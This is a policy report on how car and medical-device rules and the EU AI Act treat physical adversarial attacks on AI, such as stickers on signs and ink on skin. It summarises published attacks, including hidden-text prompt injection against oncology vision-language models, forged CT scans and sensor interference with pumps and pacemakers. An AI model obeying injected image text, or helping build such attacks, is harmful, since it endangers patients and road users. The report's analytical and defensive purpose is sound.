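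Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers assume an attacker from the start. They list what needs protection, describe how someone could cause harm and trace the steps of the attack. They then rate its impact and its feasibility. They commonly base the feasibility rating on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attack requires. Because this method leaves out motive, the engineers don't have to guess how many people will try the attack, which nobody knows. But an easy attack that no one wants to carry out can get the same rating as one that many people want to carry out.

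ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes dangerous behaviour caused by an AI component's errors or inadequate outputs. A misread sign fits that description whatever the cause. An assessor might still decide that a misreading caused by a deliberately placed sticker belongs under the security standard, since ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the two safety standards and the way their scopes are divided.

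UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. It requires a safety case and provides long lists of subjects the case must address. Security is one of them, but the standard leaves the details of a security plan to other documents and sets no pass mark. Of the standards discussed here, it is probably the easiest to apply to adversarial stickers, because the manufacturer covers accidents and attacks in one argument and doesn't have to decide first which category a sticker belongs to.

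A newer guidance document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, goes some way in the same direction. It covers the design, testing and monitoring of systems at Level 3 and Level 4, where Level 4 vehicles no longer need a driver to take over. It also "outlines cybersecurity considerations", but because it is guidance, manufacturers can decide how far to apply them.

### United States

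Manufacturers self-certify their vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, most of which concern equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. There was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech.

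Federal standards can include tests of perception. NHTSA's 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking, for example, includes track tests with another vehicle and with pedestrian dummies. The standard specifies the targets and test conditions, which suits self-certification, but none of the targets carries an adversarial pattern.

NHTSA's voluntary cybersecurity practices are more specific about attacks than R155 is. The 2022 edition advises manufacturers to consider the manipulation of sensor signals, such as altered road signs, false lidar and radar signals, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections in machine-learning systems. Because the practices are voluntary, a company can ignore this advice without breaking a rule, but it would have difficulty claiming that it had not been warned.

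NHTSA is updating its separate guidance on automated driving, which is also voluntary. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, including the safety case, testing, and driving through road works. None is about cybersecurity, though the chapters on testing and the safety case could cover it.

The agency's strongest power is to order a recall for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicle meets every standard. A demonstration by researchers can be enough to prompt one. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although there was no known malicious attack. A recall over stickers would be harder to justify because a sticker affects one place at a time and may have no complete fix, whereas the Jeep attack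 worked remotely on many vehicles and the company could fix the flaw with a software update.

### United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national system for authorising self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is close to the test in R185 and raises the same question about whether to compare safety in individual situations or across all driving.

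China has moved faster than the United States towards binding rules. Its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rule follows the draft of GTR 26 but adds more detailed provisions. The added detail could make it easier to write a specific test for altered signs. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44495, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

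### The same sticker under each set of rules

Suppose someone puts an adversarial sticker on a stop sign. Human drivers still recognise the sign, but a car with an automated driving system doesn't and drives through the junction without stopping. The table shows whether each regulation or standard would have required the manufacturer to consider such an attack beforehand.

| Rule or standard | Legal force | Does it cover the sticker? |
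|---|---|---|
| R155 | Binding where countries apply it | Arguably, as "any other relevant risk"; Annex 5 doesn't name altered signs |
| R185 | Binding from about the end of January 2027, where countries apply it | Probably, if the authority counts the sticker as foreseeable or compares the car with a human driver at that junction |
| GTR 26 | A template for national law | As for R185, once a country adopts it |
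| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | No, because nothing malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | No, although it covers accidental damage that looks the same |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, but widely used for R155 | Yes, if the manufacturer includes the camera's view of the sign in its analysis |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Probably, as an inadequate output from an AI component |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Probably, as part of the safety case |
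| US federal safety standards | Binding | No, although NHTSA could still treat the failure as a defect |
| NHTSA's cybersecurity practices | Voluntary | Yes, they name altered road signs |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Binding | Depends on how the authorities apply the comparison with a careful driver |
| GB 44721:2026 | Binding for new types from July 2027 | Depends on how closely its detailed provisions follow GTR 26 |

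A manufacturer that wanted to do the minimum could use these differences to leave the sticker out of both its ISO 21448 analysis, because the sticker is an attack, and its R155 assessment, because a sign is not an electronic component. Each decision would be defensible on its own, and if different teams prepared the two files, the company might not notice that neither covered the sticker. An authority could prevent this by asking which file deals with altered signs.

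## Can medical devices be attacked this way, and what do device regulators ask for?

Most published attacks on medical AI change an image file after a camera or scanner has produced it. These are not physical adversarial attacks, because the attacker needs access to the hospital's network or the software that handles the file. Few physical attacks have been demonstrated, and the best-known demonstrations date from 2013 to 2022. The recent experiments with heat lamps and pulsed light on vehicle sensors have no well-known counterpart in medicine.

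### Marks on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before they remove it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) tested how this ink affects a neural network sold in Europe for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, the network wrongly flagged only 3.

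The network had probably learned to associate ink with cancer, because doctors mark the moles that worry them and some of those marks end up in training images. The ink has the effect of an appearing attack, though nobody intended one, and using it takes no knowledge of machine learning. It did not hide any cancers, since the network missed one melanoma without ink and none with it.

In *Physical Attacks in Dermoscopy*, Kügler and colleagues photographed skin lesions with small, deliberate physical alterations, such as pen marks, and found that these could change the diagnoses made by research neural networks.

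Endoscopes, the cameras that doctors pass into the body, are harder to attack this way. An attacker would have to put a pattern inside the patient or on the lens, where the doctor watching the screen would probably see it.

### Light, radio waves and sound at the sensor

The experiments on medical sensors mostly involved devices without a neural network, but they still count as physical attacks because the attacker changed the signal that reached the sensor.

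An infusion pump gives a patient fluid or medicine at a set rate. Some pumps check the rate by shining infrared light across the chamber where the fluid drips. Each drop briefly blocks some of the light, and the pump counts the dips. Park, Son and colleagues (2016), in *This Ain't Your Dose*, aimed a second infrared source at the sensors of two such pumps. The attack relies on the fact that a sensor has a largest value it can report:

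$$r = \min\big(k(I + A),\; r_{\max}\big)$$

Here r is the sensor's reading, I is the pump's own light, A is the attacker's light, k is the sensor's sensitivity and r_max is the largest reading the sensor can give. If the attacker's light alone brings the reading to r_max, it stays there even when a drop blocks the pump's light. The pump does not count the drop, so it measures too little flow and delivers more fluid.

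Over ten minutes, the group's attacks made pumps deliver as much as 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid, or as little as 0.65 times. The researchers first had to analyse the pumps' software to avoid setting off the alarms, so an attacker would probably need a pump to take apart.

In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used radio signals to attack pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The wires that sense the heartbeat can also act as an antenna, so the devices registered the signals as heart activity and withheld pacing or delivered shocks. The attack worked from one to two metres away in open air, with less than 10 watts of power. When the group put the wires and the device in salt water to imitate a human body, the range fell to about five centimetres, which means an attacker would almost have to touch the patient.

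In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019) used radio waves to shift the temperature reading of a newborn incubator, which could then overheat or cool down without setting off an alarm. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Barua, Achamyeleh and Al Faruque (2022) hid tones in music to mislead the pressure sensors that keep contaminated air inside hospital isolation rooms.

The pump, pacemaker and incubator experiments changed what the whole device did, while most studies of cars did not measure effects on the whole vehicle. But the researchers worked on test benches without patients or nurses, and the products they tested may have changed since.

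### Altered image files

Attacks on stored images are much better documented. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. With full knowledge of the models, they reduced the accuracy of all three to almost zero by changing the files in ways a person would not notice.

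In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of the scans with a real tumour removed. After being warned, they still misjudged 60% of the added tumours and 87% of the removed ones. The altered scans also fooled a screening AI.

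With a hospital's permission, the group then tested whether an outsider could access the scans by secretly connecting a small computer to the scanner's network, and they intercepted images. This attack is ordinary hacking followed by forgery, and the forged scans mislead people as well as machines. If the scanner signed each image cryptographically, the hospital could detect the change.

The study is relevant to physical attacks because it tested how well clinicians protect a patient from false evidence. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on breast X-rays. Their altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right. Five radiologists, asked to spot the altered images, recognised between 29% and 71% of them. If the two kinds of error were independent, between 20% and 49% of the altered images would fool the model and go unnoticed by the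 radiologist. This is a rough estimate, since a radiologist who doesn't notice the tampering may still reach the right diagnosis.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) misled a network that detects irregular heart rhythms by making smooth changes to single-lead electrocardiograms, the kind that some watches record. Experts could not see the changes.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, are also vulnerable because they can treat text in an image as an instruction. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid small or faint text in medical images that told the models to describe a diseased organ as healthy. They made 594 attacks on four general-purpose models, and all four were susceptible. The attacks required no access to the models' weights. Developers have since replaced all four models, so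 the results provide little evidence of how often the attack works on current systems.

Clusmann and colleagues put the text into files, but someone could also write it on paper and photograph the paper next to the patient. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an image model classified the apple as an iPod. A patient who sends a chatbot a photograph of a rash controls everything in the picture, including any text. Experiments would need to test whether hidden instructions still work after being printed and photographed in a clinical setting.

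### Who would gain from a false diagnosis

A motive for an attack is easier to find in medicine than on the road. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues trace this motive to how American health care is paid for. Insurers already use software to decide which claims to pay, and some providers already choose billing codes that bring in more money. If insurers began to require an image as proof and have an AI judge it, a provider would have a reason to alter the image so that the patient's condition looked worse than it was.

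In one of their examples, a classifier labels a harmless mole malignant after a slight change to the image. In another, someone rewords a list of billing codes so that the insurer approves the claim. Neither requires breaking into a computer, because the person who submits the claim also controls the evidence.

They suggest the device could store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so the insurer can check for later changes. This would stop the provider from editing the file, but not from changing the scene. A clinic that is paid to remove moles could draw around them with a surgical pen, and the device would store a valid fingerprint of the resulting image. Better protection of files could therefore make physical attacks more attractive.

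A provider could still commit fraud in simpler ways, such as photographing a different patient's melanoma or billing for a procedure that never took place. Like knocking over a stop sign, these methods need no computed pattern, and a fraudster is likely to use one only after they stop working.

### How exposed are medical devices compared with cars?

A hospital scanner is much harder to reach than a car's camera. Staff control the room, the lighting and the position of the patient, so a stranger cannot put up an adversarial poster. A doctor can also usually repeat a scan or order a different test, whereas a car has to react within seconds. In most hospitals a clinician looks at the image as well as the AI's output.

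That review works best when the alteration is visible. A radiologist would notice a colourful patch on a chest but would not find surgical ink suspicious, and many radiologists missed the subtle changes that Zhou and colleagues made. Review also requires someone to be watching, and an infusion pump may run for hours unattended.

The main concern is people with a legitimate reason to be in the room. A patient or doctor can openly change the scene, often more than once, and see the device's output each time. An attacker outside a car company has to buy or rent a car to run the same kind of trials.

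Home devices have less protection. With a phone app that assesses moles, the user chooses the lighting, the angle and even whose skin to photograph, and a clinician may never see the image. Someone who wants a prescription or an insurance payment could exploit this, though they could also photograph a picture from the internet. Most of the harm would fall on the insurer, or on a patient who receives unnecessary treatment.

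Even if a pattern works on every copy of a product, an attacker has to use it on one patient at a time, so a single physical attack is unlikely to affect many patients.

### The binding law in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers specific security duties in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

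A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must issue updates. Failing to maintain those processes or issue updates is a prohibited act under federal law, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. The FDA can add requirements only through a formal regulation.

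Most AI devices probably fall under the law, because the FDA reads "ability to connect to the internet" broadly. A USB port is enough, even if the manufacturer never meant anyone to connect the device.

Section 524B does not define "cybersecurity" or "vulnerability", so it is less clear whether the duties extend to an altered scene. The manufacturer has to watch for and fix a neural network's reaction to ink only if that reaction counts as a cybersecurity vulnerability. The fix has to come as soon as possible if the vulnerability is critical and could cause uncontrolled risks.

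The FDA can also avoid this question by using its broader authority to ensure that devices are safe and effective, which Congress specified that section 524B does not affect. A product that flags more than half of harmless moles when there is ink on the skin performs badly, whoever drew the marks. The FDA can ask about this safety problem even if the device cannot connect to anything.

Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In one FDA example, nursing-station alarm software lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The agency may ask for more data and would probably refuse to clear the product if the data are inadequate. It could treat a newly published attack on a diagnostic model in the same way. The comparison gives the agency weaker grounds for refusal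 if the older product is just as easy to fool, because the new one then adds no risk by comparison.

### The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, partly to match new rules on quality management. It is final but not binding, so manufacturers can comply with the law in another way. The guidance mandates no specific technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). It applies to devices with software whether or not they can connect to a network, so it is broader than section 524B.

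The FDA's definitions fit hacking better than they fit an altered scene. The agency defines cybersecurity as "the process of preventing unauthorized access, modification, misuse or denial of use", and a threat as something that can cause harm "through an information system", by means such as unauthorised access or changes to information. A pen mark reaches the device through the lens, and the doctor who draws it is an authorised user, so a manufacturer could argue that the mark is not a cybersecurity matter. A carmaker could similarly argue that a road sign is not an electronic component.

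Other parts of the guidance support a wider reading. The FDA expects manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour. Drawing on skin to obtain a diagnosis would fit this definition well. The agency also states that security failures can be intentional or unintentional. The car standard ISO 21448, by contrast, excludes deliberate attacks.

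The FDA recommends two linked risk assessments, one for safety and one for security, and asks how the manufacturer transfers security risks into the safety assessment. If companies follow this advice, an altered scene is less likely to be left out of both assessments. For security, the FDA asks how easy a weakness is to exploit, much as ISO/SAE 21434 does for cars, rather than estimating the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. It also warns that a weakness a tester can exploit today will probably be easier for attackers to exploit later in the device's life.

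The threat model should cover the whole system and state its assumptions. One recommended assumption is that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data on it, a position Mirsky and colleagues reached with their small computer. Authenticating the data counters that attack. But a correctly signed image of an inked mole would still pass the check because, as the FDA points out, cryptographic authentication confirms only that nobody has changed the data, not that they are valid.

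The recommended tests have a similar limit. They include penetration testing, where specialists try to break into the product, and fuzz testing, which feeds it malformed or unexpected data. An adversarial example is usually a well-formed image, so fuzz testing is unlikely to find one. The guidance also mentions robustness and misuse cases, under which a manufacturer could include altered scenes. Penetration-test reports should describe the test's scope, methods and duration, and how independent the testers were. The same details would help a reviewer judge a test that uses adversarial patches or ink.

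One FDA recommendation fits neural networks badly. Manufacturers can submit less security documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". Retraining a network may leave its structure and connections untouched while changing which inputs fool it. A product could therefore pass a robustness test, be retrained, and go back to the FDA with only a short security update. The agency does say it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

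### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists poisoned training data, stolen models and "model evasion" among the threats the guidance names. Model evasion means crafting inputs to deceive a model, so it covers altered files and could also cover physical patterns placed in a scene.

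As far as dated sources show, the FDA has not finalized the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places the final version on the second of the FDA's two priority lists for that fiscal year, which ended in September. Blue Goat Cyber, a company that tests device security, still called the guidance a draft in an explainer it reviewed on 22 October 2026. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has said the agency is working through comments so it can issue a final version. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

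Every page of the FDA's draft is marked "Not for Implementation", so manufacturers have no duty to follow it, though reviewers could still find its recommendations useful. The draft proposes that, where the risk justifies it, manufacturers assess how robust a model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". Ink on skin is clearly foreseeable, but whether a computed pattern is foreseeable is open to argument, as it is under the new UN rules for automated driving.

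The draft also asks for a description of each model detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. A reviewer or a contracted laboratory could build a substitute model from this description and use it to design a transfer attack. The researchers who tested production cars had much less information about the models they attacked.

For devices that help a doctor decide, the FDA emphasizes how well the doctor and the device perform together. In a reader study, clinicians interpret images with and without the AI, and the manufacturer compares the results. Adding some altered scenes would show whether clinicians catch the AI's errors or accept them. This would be a system-level test, which is often missing for cars, and manufacturers already know how to run one.

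The draft advises manufacturers to monitor products after sale for changes in the input data and in the model's performance. The FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a change when the process is highly automated. Monitoring could reveal that one clinic's moles were suddenly being rated much more dangerous than those at other clinics, but a single altered image would have too little effect on the average to be noticed.

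The FDA is considering generative AI separately. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Both factors matter for hidden instructions, since a doctor may catch a false answer that an autonomous system would act on. It would also help to consider how easily an outsider can influence the input, since this is much easier with an app that accepts any photograph than with a scanner in a locked room.

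### AAMI CR515 and what reviewers now ask

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, published a report called CR515 on machine learning cybersecurity. AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025) describes the report's scope as threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. The report lists 15 types of threat, including adversarial evasion, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. It also links the security assessment to the harm a patient could suffer.

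The FDA has added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, as AAMI (2026) announced in March. The entry took effect on 19 February 2026, according to Arnett (2026). Recognition lets a manufacturer refer to the document in its application but doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Arnett expects that hospitals may also ask about the report when they buy equipment.

The FDA may expect more than the law requires. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions about AI devices. Some of these questions concern products with only one USB port, or products for which the agency had never asked for security documents. A manufacturer waiting for approval has a strong reason to answer even if it could argue that no rule requires it to.

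The firm's examples are about control of data, poisoned training data and access to personal data. They don't show that reviewers ask about marks on skin or light aimed at a sensor. A law firm also sees mainly its own clients' applications and has an interest in telling companies they need advice.

Security companies already offer more specific tests. Blue Goat Cyber (2026) suggests testing models with standard attack algorithms and adversarial patches, and checking that the device refers doubtful cases to a person. It says these are its own examples, not an FDA checklist, and that neither the final guidance nor the draft requires evasion testing for every device seeking clearance. It also recommends listing model files in the software bill of materials. A reviewer could then see whether a product is built on a public model, since a transfer attack would be easier to design against such a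 product.

| US document | Legal force | What it offers on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding for cyber devices | Duties on vulnerabilities, with no definition of the term |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, not binding | Threat modelling, misuse and testing, with definitions centred on information systems |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled software, January 2025 | Draft, not for implementation | Names model evasion and proposes robustness and reader studies |
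| AAMI CR515 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | Lists adversarial evasion as a threat |

### The EU Medical Device Regulation

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. Under Annex I, they must also set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. Like the FDA's definitions, these requirements apply more clearly to hacking than to a physical attack such as a mark on a patient. Non-binding official guidance from 2019 explains the security requirements in more detail. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for many of the same products.

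More broadly, the annex also requires manufacturers to reduce risks from reasonably foreseeable external influences, such as magnetic fields and electromagnetic effects. This requirement doesn't depend on intent, so it should cover radio interference with an incubator's sensor whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty appliance. Ordinary tests for electromagnetic interference may still miss a signal that an attacker has tuned to a particular circuit.

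Manufacturers also have to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most software that informs a diagnosis needs a certificate from a government-designated private body. That body could already ask how a skin-cancer product performs on inked skin, without first deciding whether the ink is an attack.

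## What does the EU AI Act require, and of which products?

Unlike the UN vehicle regulations and the American law on device cybersecurity, the EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions adversarial examples. It does so in Article 15, which sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Those requirements don't apply yet. When they do, they will bind the makers of most AI medical devices directly but apply to cars only through later vehicle legislation.

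### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

Paragraph 5 first requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Changing the output is enough, even without breaking into the system, so a stranger who puts a patch in front of a camera fits this wording better than the FDA's definition of cybersecurity, which centres on unauthorised access. The words "third parties" are more of a problem in medicine, where they may leave out the people with the clearest motive and the easiest access. A clinic that draws around harmless moles to bill for removing them is an authorised user of the device, and so is a patient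 with a skin-cancer app.

The attacker must also act "by exploiting system vulnerabilities", a term the Act doesn't define. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with rules written by people. A computed patch meets this test, but a light that blinds the sensor doesn't, because the rules would receive the same useless signal. Blinding a sensor could still fall under the general duty of resilience, but probably not under the more detailed duties on AI attacks.

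Protective measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues read this wording as an acknowledgement that no complex model can resist every attack. Whether a measure is appropriate depends on the product's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain. A manufacturer that rates an attack as unlikely can justify doing little about it, as under the UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules.

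The Act requires measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. These include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. "Where appropriate" lets a manufacturer leave a measure out, but Nolte and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer must at least assess the training data, the model and the inputs separately.

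For a skin-cancer app, the five verbs could mean the following:

- Prevent: train the network on marked skin.
- Detect: recognise ink or an unusual pattern in the photograph.
- Respond: ask for a new photograph.
- Resolve: retrain the network after an attack.
- Control: have a doctor confirm the result before anyone operates.

A more robust network would meet only the first of these duties.

The clause covers altered scenes as well as altered files, because input data under the Act include data "directly acquired by" the system, such as a picture from its own camera (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

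### The same ink, by accident or on purpose

A surgeon who marks a mole before an operation isn't trying to mislead anyone, so the ink falls under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Nolte and colleagues point out that this is stricter than paragraph 5, which says only "resilient", perhaps because a manufacturer has more control over accidents than over attackers. A manufacturer could therefore have a stricter duty to handle a purple line that a surgeon draws routinely than the same line drawn by an outsider to deceive.

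This is odd, but it does less harm than the division between the car standards, because both duties are in one article and apply to the same product. A manufacturer therefore can't leave the ink out of its analysis by calling it an attack.

### No threat model, metric or threshold

Article 15 doesn't specify how much knowledge of the model a manufacturer should assume an attacker has. A manufacturer could test against an attacker who has the model's weights or against one who has only a pen and no knowledge of the model, and the results would differ greatly.

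It also sets no metric. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph on benchmarks doesn't name cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often measure robustness as a loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}$$

A is the model's accuracy, first on ordinary inputs and then on altered ones, and a smaller Δ means a more robust model. The result depends on what counts as accuracy. The 2019 study of surgical ink shows how much:

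| Measure | Without ink | With ink | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions judged correctly | 86% | 55% | 31 points worse |
| Harmless moles judged correctly | 84% | 46% | 38 points worse |
| Melanomas detected | 96% | 100% | 4 points better |

A manufacturer that reported only the share of melanomas detected could present the network as fully robust to ink.

Article 15 also sets no threshold for deciding whether a loss of 31 points is acceptable. The Act regulates whole systems, while most research measures models. Nolte and colleagues think a manufacturer should assess each component and combine the results, but the Act gives no method for combining them.

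### The standards that should fill the gaps

The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by 30 April 2025, but the main drafts on cybersecurity and robustness were still in consultation in 2026.

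CEN and CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria, so it addresses both the threat model and the threshold. But the draft covers every kind of high-risk system, and its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so that clause can hardly contain a separate pass mark for each kind of medical device.

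The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" and illustrates it with artificial noise. This fits altered image files better than physical attacks, which can use a large, obvious patch. The Act's own wording isn't limited to small perturbations. The draft also defines model evasion, much more broadly, as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which would include a patch. A manufacturer that tested only for faint noise would therefore be reading the draft too narrowly, though the definition of an adversarial example makes that an easy mistake. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft allows an alternative if the manufacturer justifies it in the technical documentation.

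The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), Germany's standards institute. As of June, CEN and CENELEC listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive consultation. They would then leave comments for the next version. If this happens with prEN 18282, an objection to the "small perturbation" definition may not change the first edition.

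A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. Comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The draft's requirements are high-level and apply across sectors, so it is also unlikely to set a threshold specific to one product.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is older and more technical. Part 1, a report from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which can establish certified robustness. Certified robustness could serve as a metric, but the tester still has to choose the range of input changes, and robustness to small pixel changes is weak evidence of robustness to ink or a printed patch. Following the series also creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

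Later standards may have to set the thresholds for particular products. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, directs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together.

### Why medical devices and cars are in different lists

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of these laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the vast majority of AI medical devices, because a notified body (the EU's term for a designated private assessor) has to examine them. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may be excluded.

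Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 applies to them directly. The manufacturer doesn't need a separate approval, because the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. Bodies already designated under the device laws can check these requirements if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

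Vehicles are in Section B, and most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply to them directly. But two clauses require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain acts on AI safety components in vehicles. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* gives the clause for the general type-approval law, and the European Commission's *Article 109* gives the clause for the law on vehicle safety and automated driving.

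These clauses have applied since 27 July 2026, but they impose no duty on carmakers. The Commission could consider adversarial examples and still not mention them. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, sector laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", but a preamble isn't strictly binding and the phrase sets no date.

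According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the Commission's latest amendment to the EU rules on automated driving entered into force on 24 March 2026. That was four months before the clauses required the Commission to consider Article 15. The next opportunity to consider it will come if the EU incorporates the new UN regulation on automated driving through an act that these clauses cover.

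| Product | Section of Annex I | How Article 15 reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device needing third-party assessment | A | Directly, through the device's conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | B, since July 2026 | Through requirements the Commission must add to the machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Car | B | Through future vehicle rules that take it "into account" | None |

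The clause will therefore bind medicine first, although researchers have demonstrated far more physical attacks on road vehicles. Counting studies understates this mismatch, because most of the physical attacks on medical equipment targeted devices without a neural network, and the Act does not cover devices without AI. The remaining medical attacks mainly involve marks on skin.

Starting with medicine can still be justified. Article 15(5) also covers altered image files, for which the medical evidence is much stronger, and insurance fraud provides a motive, while a comparable motive for attacks on the road is hard to find. But medicine comes first because of how the Act sorts product laws, not because of a comparison of attacks.

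### The attempt to move medical devices

Medical devices nearly joined cars in Section B. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have delayed the high-risk duties but kept the two sections. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes the European Parliament's Amendment 44 of 26 March 2026, which would have abolished Section A and moved every law in it to Section B, including those on medical devices and diagnostic tests.

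The device industry wanted this change. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe argued for a single route through the device laws. It said that these laws were already rigorous, and that a second set of duties would add paperwork and delay patients' access to new products without improving safety.

The argument is reasonable for quality management and risk files, where the two sets of rules overlap. It is weaker for adversarial examples, because the security requirements in the EU's device regulation don't mention inputs designed to mislead a model. Under Parliament's plan, the duty to address such inputs would have had to wait for new device legislation.

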